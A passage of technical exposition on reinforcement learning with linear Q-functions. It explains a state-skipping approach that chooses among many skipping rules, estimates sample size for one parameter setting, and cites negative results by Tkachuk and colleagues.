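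Skipping states where the actions' values differ by at most α can lose up to Hα in value over an episode. A smaller α reduces this loss but allows larger coefficients in the linear functions. Which states to skip is also unknown, so the learner considers many possible skipping rules when choosing a policy, keeps those whose estimates are reliable, and selects the one with the highest estimated value at the start of the episode. This is safe because each remaining estimate approximates the value of some achievable policy, and at least one of these policies is nearly optimal.

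Nobody has found a computationally efficient way to do this search. The sample size is polynomial but very large. With H = 10, d = 10, C_0 = 2 and ε = 1, the formula for evaluation gives about 3 × 10^11 trajectories before constants and logarithms. The linear assumption also has to hold for every policy. Tkachuk and colleagues cite negative results for trajectory data when only the evaluated or optimal policy has a Q-function in the class, and when all policies do but the class is not linear.
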